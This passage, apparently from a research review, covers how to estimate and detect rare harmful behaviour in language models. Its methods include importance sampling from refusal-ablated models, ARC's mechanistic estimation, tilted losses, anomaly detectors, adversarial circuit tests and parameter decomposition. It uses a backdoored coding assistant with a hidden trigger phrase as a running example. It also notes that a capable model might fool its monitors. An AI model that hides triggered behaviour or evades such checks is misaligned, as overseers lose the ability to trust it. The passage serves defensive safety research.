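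Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding a direction to its activations that discourages refusal. They then reweight each reply by the ratio of its likelihood under the original model to its likelihood under the unsafe one. These ratios can become extreme over a long reply, so the researchers blend the two models' predictions or return to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

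Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. One rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. The lower figure is too small to check with 10,000 samples, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

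These estimates also depend on a second model that judges which replies are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a true probability of one in a million will look about a hundred times higher.

Pernice and Aranguri also use an unsafe model, but they extrapolate from it. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that has lost its refusal direction, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises. For example, if the rate is 10% at a share of 0.6 and 1% at 0.7, the line gives one in 100,000 for the original model. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tested whether the method could identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while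 using up to 30 times fewer replies, and did better than importance sampling. The test shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its probability estimates are accurate. The straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models.

Building an unsafe model often requires examples of the rare behaviour, which a tester may not have. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the model's weights to make the event more likely. A smooth substitute for the event guides the training, and a penalty keeps the new model close to the original. They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For particular tokens appearing with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800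 times as efficient as sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is rough but enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a reply as the path of a random process. Its method repeatedly alters parts of the reply and favours changes that raise a score. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it never produced one with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

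*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no second model to generate replies. It extends a fixed number of partial replies, each with a weight, and regularly uses the model's internal activations to sort them into groups that look similarly likely to end in harm. Each group then gets about the same number of copies of its replies, and the copies share the group's total weight equally. If a promising group has a total weight of 0.002 and receives 100 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is the total weight of the replies that turn out harmful. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method forms the groups. With poor groups, though, most individual estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

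All these methods take the prompt as given, so they can't reveal the assistant's backdoor unless the prompt contains the phrase. Without the phrase, the probability of a security hole is tiny, and an accurate estimate will be tiny too. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt instead. They generate random strings of tokens and use splitting to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies. This requires only the model's replies, so they could also test the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long replies. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. But the probabilities apply to the random prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

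### Estimating without trusting samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, is developing an alternative called mechanistic estimation. According to ARC, researchers using this method must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, researchers can't assume that they are correlated on others. The aim is to detect a model that behaves well on every input anyone checks but badly on other inputs.

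ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict mechanistic estimation is. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampling-based estimate would be 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because the tests establish the output only for those 100 inputs. This looks absurd if the network always returns 1. ARC replies that such a regularity must have a reason, and that the estimator should receive an explanation of it as a separate input.

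With the right explanation of a network, an estimator can do much better than sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If a backdoor met all three at once on one input in a million, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

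ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that suitable explanations always exist. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation, such that the estimator

- takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, up to a constant factor;
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what averaging those runs would achieve;
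- is mechanistic, a term that ARC has not formally defined.

The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and it doesn't have to be understandable to people. The full version requires estimates that are accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. A more practical version also requires that an algorithm can find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network.

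The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling because some networks behave partly at random, and for those networks hardly any method works better than trying inputs. ARC expects an estimator that always matches sampling to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones, but hasn't shown this.

### Results for random networks

ARC's main method so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve.

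To see how the method works, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. This calculation uses only the weights and the input distribution, without running the neuron on any input.

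After one layer, the activations are no longer normally distributed or independent, so the method carries forward estimates of all the cumulants up to some order K. It calculates the effect of each weight matrix directly and approximates the effect of each ReLU.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this to fully connected networks with random weights. They prove that for a fixed depth, a large width n and a sufficiently small target error, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while most of the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the method needed around 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times fewer with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when K reached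 4. The method was often slower in running time because nobody had optimized the code.

Cumulant propagation also outperformed sampling on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the output of the four-layer networks to a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and gave each method about as much computation as 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000.

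### Trained networks remain unsolved

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that these results do not carry over to trained networks. In a wide random network, the higher-order cumulants contribute little, so the method can safely drop them, but training can make particular ones important. A backdoor might well do this, since it can respond to a combination of several words but not to any of them alone.

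ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which higher-order cumulants to track and to update that advice at every training step, partly because the structure might be hard to find in the finished weights. It has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. One of its researchers says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning learned structure into advice.

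The estimates are differentiable, so a developer could in principle train a network to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### A different standard for explanations

In mechanistic estimation, an explanation is good if it leads to the right probability. Leaving the feature for the assistant's hidden phrase out of a description raises the average loss by only 0.000005, but it changes the estimated probability of a security hole from one in a million to zero, an error with infinite Itakura–Saito loss.

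The probability of harm is defined only once someone specifies what counts as harm and which inputs to consider. The test for harm must be a precise computation, but it need not be simple. Wu and Hilton suggest, for example, that code could count as buggy if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains bugs. ARC imagines a team of AI models investigating each output, but acknowledges that a more capable model might learn to fool the team.

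The input distribution has to include the dangerous inputs. If it includes only present-day requests, the correct estimate for the model that behaves normally until 2032 would be zero. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* proposes a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in deployment. Catastrophe must then be defined so strictly that a safe model would never meet the definition by accident.

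Real requests don't follow a known formula, so ARC accepts that someone will have to learn their distribution from samples. It argues that this is compatible with its rule, because training may have shaped a model's weights to look safe, while nothing has shaped real requests that way. The argument is reasonable for ordinary users, but it doesn't cover attackers, who choose their inputs to cause harm.

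## Can relevance be tied to a safety behaviour or a threat distribution?

An estimate of harm depends on what counts as harm and which inputs to consider, and these two choices can also decide what a coarse description keeps. Researchers can rank details by how much they reveal about a chosen behaviour, replace ordinary data with threatening inputs, or give the worst errors extra weight. Each method can give a rare feature far more weight than its variance would. But they all work poorly for a behaviour that nobody has described and that never appears in the data.

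### Information about a chosen observable

The mutual information between two variables, I(A; B), is the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. A method called the information bottleneck uses it to define relevance. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, describe it as a search for the compressed description H of some data V that minimizes

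I(V; H) − β I(H; E)

The analyst chooses E, the relevance variable. The first term measures how much information the description stores, the second measures how much of it is about E, and β sets the trade-off between them. If V is a recorded speech and E is its transcript, the best description keeps whatever helps to identify the words and drops background noise, however loud.

When β is small, the best description keeps nothing. At a critical value it starts to track one feature, and at higher values it adds others, so β works as a cutoff for which features are kept.

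*Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that most renormalization schemes need an explicit ordering of details before they start. Mutual-information renormalization gets its ordering from the system itself. V is a block of the magnet, and E is everything beyond a buffer zone around it. The method keeps a fixed number of variables, computed from V, that best predict E, so it discards anything that affects only the block's near neighbours.

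Gordon and colleagues prove that this agrees with the physicists' definition of relevance in systems with short-range interactions. With a thick buffer and strong compression, the best description depends on the block only through the variable that is most relevant under renormalization. They also solved the equations numerically for a critical Ising model on a narrow cylinder, and the description tracked the magnetization, as predicted.

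One could try the same idea on a language model, with V as the activations early in a conversation and E as the text much later. The coding assistant's hidden phrase would be the kind of detail this method is meant to keep, because it determines code hundreds of words later. But mutual information is an average, so the phrase might still add very little to it.

### When the observable is a safety behaviour

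Suppose E records only whether the assistant's reply contains a security hole, and 5% of replies contain one by accident. A tenth of requests are for code in C, and the rate is 14% for those and 4% for other languages. Knowing whether a request is for C then provides 0.0099 bits of information about E on average.

When the hidden phrase appears, it makes a security hole certain, which provides log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits of information. But it appears in one request in a million, so it provides only 0.0000043 bits on average. By this average, the choice of programming language is about 2,300 times as relevant to security as the backdoor.

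A method with room for a fixed number of variables would therefore drop the phrase long before the language. The full information bottleneck is more favourable to the phrase because it also penalises storage. A variable that is nearly always "absent" takes only 0.00002 bits to store, so the phrase is worth keeping once β exceeds about 5, while the language needs a β nearly ten times as large. However, keeping the phrase improves the objective by only about 0.0002 bits at β = 50. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) notes that information is hard to estimate from finite data. In a sample that doesn't contain the phrase, its estimated information is zero.

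Definitions based on expected values have the same weakness. *The renormalisation group via statistical inference* (2014) treats two states of a system as equivalent if all relevant observables have the same expected values in both. In the example, the expected share of replies with a security hole is 5% without the backdoor and 5.0001% with it.

An average criterion can even reward an analyst for discarding weak signals. Nguyen and colleagues define the amount of coarse-graining as the share of predictive information lost:

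κ = [I(x; y) − I(x̃; y)] / I(x; y)

Here x is the original input, x̃ is the coarse version, and y is the quantity to predict. They studied linear regression, in which a model learns one coefficient per feature. Let q be the fraction of features kept, η the share of the signal in those features, γ the original number of features per training example, and S the signal-to-noise ratio. If the model keeps fewer features than it has training examples, the average error, in units of the noise variance, is

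[(1 − η)S + qγ] / (1 − qγ)

The first term in the numerator comes from the lost signal, and the terms in qγ come from estimating many coefficients with limited data. With 900 features, 1,200 examples and S = 4, keeping every feature gives an error of 3. The stronger half of the features has 87.5% of the signal in this setup, and keeping only that half lowers the error to 1.4, even though it loses 25% of the predictive information. The model has no rare features, but a rule that keeps the stronger features first discards those that predict almost nothing on average.

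### Changing the data

An analyst can also keep an average criterion and change what it averages over. If p is the distribution of ordinary inputs and q is a threat distribution, the analyst can use the mixture

(1 − w)p + wq

where w is the share of threatening inputs. These might be red-team prompts (which testers write to provoke harmful behaviour) or requests with suspected triggers. Suppose they make up a tenth of the data and one in 100 contains the hidden phrase. Leaving the phrase out of the description now adds 0.005 to the average loss, 1,000 times as much as before. But the variance of its feature is still only 0.1, so PCA would rank it below all 1,000 ordinary directions. The choice of data and the choice of criterion both matter.

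Enriching the data with triggers made dictionaries much more reliable at detecting the Gaperon backdoors, but the researchers already knew those triggers. The method in *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) needs only a few examples of a subject. It retrieves similar passages from a large corpus and fine-tunes an existing dictionary on the resulting data to produce a Specialized Sparse Autoencoder. In one experiment, 9,200 tokens of physics papers were used to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The specialized dictionary had features for more of the rare physics terms than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by keywords, especially on physics text in a different format.

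Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether such a dictionary helps to remove an unwanted signal. A small classifier had been trained to tell professors from nurses only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. After they removed gender-related features, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with one specialized from five example biographies.

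This is a substantial gain, but retraining the classifier after the removal nearly eliminated it, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%. The researchers also chose which features to remove by their effect on gender prediction in a balanced dataset, which an auditor looking for an unknown bias could not do.

Fine-tuning a dictionary on a narrow subject can make it worse at reconstructing other text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, instead freeze the original dictionary and train a second one, with 1,024 entries, to predict the original's reconstruction error on the new subject. On Russian text, adding the second dictionary's output raised the explained variance from 46% to 73% for one model. The effect on general text was under 1%. By comparison, fine-tuning a whole dictionary on United Nations debates gave the best results on the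 debates but reduced the explained variance on general text from 72% to 52%.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) recommends training dictionaries on a single domain. The paper reports that this gives more specific and interpretable medical features. It also concludes from the small unexplained variance that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn every feature the domain requires. That conclusion is too strong, because features that are rare even within medicine barely affect the unexplained variance.

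Naming a concept doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has a feature for it either. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature that matched "purple underparts" in an experiment on bird photographs, but none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed a bird with them. The paper attributes the failure to the trait's rarity in the image collection.

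A contrast set is a more targeted kind of threat data. It consists of pairs that differ in the behaviour of interest, and the analyst ranks each feature by

|average activation on one side − average activation on the other|

*SAFER* (2025) applies this to a reward model, which scores replies during the training of an assistant. It compares the replies that people chose with those they rejected in a safety dataset. GPT-4o then rates the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and the method keeps only those with the top score. This can pick out a faint feature if it differs consistently between chosen and rejected replies. But it will miss a feature that fires equally on both or never fires on either, and it will discard a dangerous feature if GPT-4o does not recognize it as related to safety.

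### Weighting the worst losses

Tail-weighted objectives use the size of each loss to decide how much it counts, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which inputs are dangerous. One such objective is the mean of the worst fraction α of losses, known as conditional value at risk:

CVaR = the minimum over c of c + (1/α) × average of max(L − c, 0)

In the running example, a description adds a loss of 5 on one input in a million and nothing on the rest. With α = 1%, the mean of the worst losses is 0.000005/0.01 = 0.0005, since nearly all of the inputs in the worst 1% have no added loss. The mean rises to 0.05 with α = 0.01% and to 5 when α is one in a million.

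The other common choice is the exponentially tilted loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define it for N inputs with losses Lᵢ as

(1/t) × ln[(1/N) Σ exp(t·Lᵢ)]

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when the tilt t is near zero, and it approaches the largest loss as t grows. During training, each input has a weight proportional to exp(t·Lᵢ). The average of the exponential inside the logarithm also determines the rate function in large deviation theory, as *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) makes explicit. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) notes that such objectives have a long history in finance and in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

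The example gives these values:

| Tilt t | Tilted loss | Rare input's share of the training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.000005 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 77% |
| 5 | 2.2 | over 99.9% |

The change is abrupt because the tilted loss is also the solution to a game against an adversary. The adversary may replace the input distribution p with any other distribution q, but pays a penalty for moving away from p:

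tilted loss = the maximum over q of (average loss under q) − KL(q‖p)/t

Making the phrase appear in every request raises the average loss to 5 but incurs a penalty of ln(1,000,000)/t = 13.8/t. At t = 1, the penalty far exceeds the gain. At t = 5, it is 2.8, which leaves the adversary with a net gain of 2.2.

CVaR corresponds to a different restriction, in which the adversary can make any input at most 1/α times as likely. The factor 1/α is the ratio R that limits how far an average over ordinary data carries over to a threat distribution. With α = 0.01%, the adversary can raise the phrase's frequency from one in a million to one in 100, which makes the average loss 0.05, as it was when the phrase spread among users. An analyst can therefore set α if they can say how much more common an attacker could make any input.

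### Large losses are not always harmful

Tail weighting gives more weight to inputs that the description handles badly, whether or not the consequences are serious. Suppose the description also has a loss of 5 on garbled text, which makes up one request in 1,000. At a high tilt, garbled text then gets 1,000 times the weight of the hidden phrase. If the loss on garbled text is 6, a tilt of 5 multiplies that ratio by e⁵, or about 150. An analyst can avoid this by using a loss that measures harm, but must then specify what counts as harm.

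Muhamed and colleagues applied the tilted loss to dictionaries to find features for rare and possibly dangerous concepts. In a 64-entry dictionary for a tiny language model, a tilt of 10⁹ reduced the largest reconstruction errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly increased the average error. On physics text, a higher tilt gave features to a larger proportion of rare tokens. The features also became broader, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as making concepts easier to detect but harder to control precisely. An auditor who uses a broad feature as a warning sign is likely to get more false alarms.

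These experiments did not include backdoors or deception, and the improvement on biographies came from a dictionary trained with the ordinary average loss. Muhamed and colleagues define the tilted loss over each small batch of training data, which weakens it. The tiny model's dictionary used batches of 64. With the losses in the running example, about one batch in 15,600 would contain the rare input, so even at an infinite tilt the average over batches could be at most 64 × 0.000005 = 0.00032. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a running estimate of the tilted loss across batches. Training still takes more steps at high tilts, because the objective becomes less smooth.

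Vafaii and colleagues speed up the learning of rare features instead of reweighting the inputs. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained with their method on about 6 million tokens matched a public dictionary trained on 8 billion in a test of how well single features detect known concepts. But a feature that occurs once per million tokens would appear only about six times in those 6 million.

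### What no weighting can recover

Reweighting can't help with an event that is missing from the sample, because the adversary in the tilted loss can only shift weight among the N inputs the analyst has. If none of those inputs contains the hidden phrase, the tilted loss in the example is zero at every tilt.

Gordon and colleagues stress that features are relevant only relative to a task. This also creates a problem before any data is collected, because someone looking for an unknown backdoor may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and so have no E to put into the formula.

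Generated inputs answer the first objection in part. Testers or other models can write prompts that ordinary users never would, and these can reveal any behaviour that responds to a broad kind of request. They are much less likely to reveal an arbitrary password. If the trigger is three words from a list of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and trying 100 million a day would take about 3,400 years. A search guided by the network's gradients can be far faster if part of the trigger has part of the effect. If the trigger works like a cryptographic function, a near miss gives no clue. (Adversarial ablation avoids this search by changing internal components directly.)

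### Starting from a broad behaviour

An analyst who doesn't know the trigger may still be able to name a behaviour it would cause, such as writing insecure code. How much this helps depends on how often the behaviour occurs by accident. If 5% of ordinary replies contain security holes, the hidden phrase is 20 times as common among those replies as it is overall, but it still appears in only one in 50,000 of them. If the assistant never otherwise sent passwords to an outside server, a search for replies that did so would return only those caused by the backdoor. A narrow behaviour is therefore a better observable, but it is also easier to overlook when listing behaviours.

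Feature dictionaries may be useful at this stage. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) reviews large evaluations in which dictionaries did worse than simple methods at detecting or steering concepts researchers had named in advance. In one evaluation, across 113 classification tasks, a classifier using dictionary features did no better than one using the model's activations directly. But dictionaries have done well at finding concepts nobody had named. For example, given data on which headlines attract the most readers, they can suggest which properties of a headline predict its success.

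An auditor could similarly ask which features predict insecure code, without guessing the phrase. But the auditor would still need a target, and the data would have to contain the phrase.

Steering removes the second requirement, because an auditor can add a feature's direction to the activations on ordinary prompts and see whether the behaviour appears. In the Gaperon models, steering with some features produced German. But a model can have features for German, or for insecure code, without a backdoor, so finding such a feature doesn't show that a hidden phrase activates it.

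### Looking for anything unusual

Instead of describing the threat, a defender can describe safe inputs and flag everything else. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained detectors on about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. Their simpler method groups the safe examples into clusters by their dictionary features. It then scores a new example by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre μ:

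score = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, over the features j that fire most often on safe data

On the five larger models, this method had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. The gap is wider at a fixed false-alarm rate. When 5% of safe examples raised an alarm, the best detector without unsafe training data caught 46–73% of unsafe ones, depending on the model, while the probe caught 91–96%. If a trigger appears once in a million requests, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50,000 false alarms for every request that contains the trigger.

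Harmless text unlike the training data is a bigger problem. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe training data, the simpler method's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across all six models, and on three of them it did worse than guessing. They raised the AUROC back to at least 0.96 by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. This takes few labels, but it again requires examples of the threat.

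The formula also defines relevance by frequency. A feature that responds only to a hidden trigger never fires on safe data, so the sum leaves it out, and the trigger can be detected only if more common features change too. Including every feature would remove this exclusion, but it reduced the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.78 on one of the larger models and from 0.86 to 0.77 on another.

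## What changes when relevance is judged by the worst case?

A tilted loss gives large errors more weight, but it still averages over a sample. Under a worst-case criterion, a detail is relevant if leaving it out could ever cause a large error, however rarely. How strict this is depends on what researchers allow to vary:

- They can vary the input, looking for the one on which the coarse description differs most from the network. For the coding assistant, that would be a request with the hidden phrase.
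- They can vary the values that stand in for the discarded part. A description that leaves out a component has to put something in its place, such as its average activation, and may be accurate with one replacement but not with another.
- They can vary which of the discarded components they remove, and by how much. Removing all of them together may change nothing, while removing half of them changes the output a lot.

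### Searching for the inputs a circuit gets wrong

A circuit is a small set of a network's components that researchers believe performs a particular task. It is a coarse description of the network for that task, and researchers have mostly tested circuits by their average performance. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. The tasks were:

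- indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 Small reads that Tiffany and Sean went somewhere and Sean gave a basketball to someone, and has to name Tiffany;
- docstring, in which a four-layer model predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function;
- greater-than, in which GPT-2 Small completes a phrase such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

The first test ran each circuit on one input while everything outside the circuit took its values from a second input, called the patch input. It measured the KL divergence between the full network's prediction and the circuit's. Combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 patch inputs gave a million pairs for each task. In a second test, the patch input matched the original input except in the details the task depends on, such as the names.

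| Task | Patch input | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the network is almost certain of a word, a divergence of 7 means the circuit gives that word a probability of only about 0.001. With matched patch inputs, the IOI circuit does fairly well on average, but its worst divergence is 15 times the mean. In one bad case, Jacob gives a necklace to someone after an outing with Stephen. The network correctly answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob". With arbitrary patch inputs, the IOI circuit is already poor on average, so searching for extremes adds less.

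Kisses and necklaces were common among the worst IOI cases, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This can't be the whole explanation, since four of the ten worst cases with arbitrary patch inputs involved a basketball. The greater-than circuit was much more robust, and its top answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases with arbitrary patch inputs.

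These are the worst results in a random sample, and a search that optimized the inputs might find worse ones. The paper gives a formula for how many samples are needed to bound a percentile. For example, 1,736 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 99% confidence. But that bound doesn't cover the remaining 1% of inputs, which could include every request with a rare trigger.

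*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) found a similar weakness by testing whether circuits reproduce a network's mistakes. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 IOI prompts. When average activations replaced the discarded parts, four circuits agreed with the network on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Failing to reproduce any of the mistakes would lower average agreement across all prompts by less than one percentage point.

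The missing information was in the discarded components. Restoring selected attention heads with 63 additions to the original circuit raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points.

The rarity of mistakes does not fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce them. On a set of science questions, a Gemma model was wrong on 38% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find its circuit. Yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80% of the right answers and only 54% of the wrong ones. Part of the gap in such cases arises because wrong answers tend to win by small margins, so they are easier to change. Giving mistakes half the total weight in the search for an IOI circuit raised the share of mistakes it reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

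### What replaces the discarded part

Some of the failures in the 2024 tests came from the patch input. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same patch input, a function with a parameter called "file", and in all seven the circuit wrongly answered "file" for the original function. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took the worst of all the pairs, so they were searching over replacement values as well as inputs.

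*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the usual score can favour a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour less well than another of the same size, because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings the researchers selected. A large divergence therefore shows that the discarded part can affect the output, which may be what matters for safety, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is missing a step of the computation.

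*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses formal verification to check circuits in small image classifiers against every value the discarded activations could take over a continuous range of inputs. Circuits found the usual way, by replacing discarded activations with zeros or averages, stayed within the permitted error over the whole range in only 33–63% of cases, while circuits found by verifying the whole range at each step always did.

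The verified circuits were about the same size as the others, but the stricter test took much longer. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, finding a verified circuit took about 90 minutes instead of a tenth of a second.

### Components that cancel

Suppose one component of the coding assistant adds 5 to the score for running a risky command, while another subtracts 5. Multiply each by a mask, which is 1 if the component is intact and 0 if it is gone. The score then changes by

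5(m_A − 1) − 5(m_B − 1) = 5(m_A − m_B)

| Mask on the +5 component | Mask on the −5 component | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | +5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 |

An analyst who removes both components sees no change and may conclude that neither matters. But if later fine-tuning disabled only the second component, the score would rise by 5 and the assistant might run the command.

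Parameter decomposition is a way of describing networks that takes such cases into account. It treats a component as unimportant on an input only if one can remove it by any amount, in any combination with the other unimportant components, without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

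These look like the pieces of a singular value decomposition, but training chooses them, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A separate function predicts each piece's causal importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. The masks and the masked matrix are then

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c, with each r_c anywhere from 0 to 1

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ

A piece with importance 1 always stays intact. A piece with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, and one with importance 0.4 can have any mask from 0.4 to 1. Ideally, the network's output stays nearly the same for every choice of the r's. Training also pushes the importances towards zero, so a piece should keep a high importance only if removing it does damage.

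Requiring this for every combination rules out decompositions that merely memorize the network's outputs. Without the requirement, a decomposition could contain one invented piece for each training text, which reproduces the network's output on that text and is switched off for all others. It would fit the data perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works. Under the stricter rule, the decomposition must still reproduce the output when the pieces for other texts are switched on, so the descriptions of two inputs can be combined into one that works for both.

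### Random and adversarial masks

Nobody can test every combination, so the 2025 method draws the r's at random. This is enough for the pair of components that cancel, because random masks change the score by about 1.7 on average. But random masks rarely find damage that takes many coordinated removals. Suppose 500 components each add 0.01 to the score and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Random masks typically change the total by only about 0.09, while removing just the 500 positive components lowers it by 5. (Adversarial images exploit the same arithmetic.)

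The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They kept the random masks in training and added adversarial ones, which an optimizer chooses to make the output differ as much as possible from the original. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were important for each token.

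The effect of adversarial masks is clearest on single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of pieces that would preserve this prediction, using different masks in the search:

| Masks used in the search | Pieces kept | "Her" with the rest removed | "Her" under random masks | "Her" under adversarial masks |
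|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random only | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and indicate that a pronoun will follow. Together they give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, a sign that something is missing. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces are enough to produce the word but not to suppress the computations that favour other words. Random masks did not expose this problem. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her".

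On another prompt, "< u , v", the intact model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that produce the second attention layer's output at the last position lowers this to 0.015, so those pieces matter. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the corresponding pieces from their coarse description of the prediction. With all the discarded pieces switched off, the probability stayed near 1, as if the removed pieces were unimportant. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 found in the model itself.

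### What the stricter test costs

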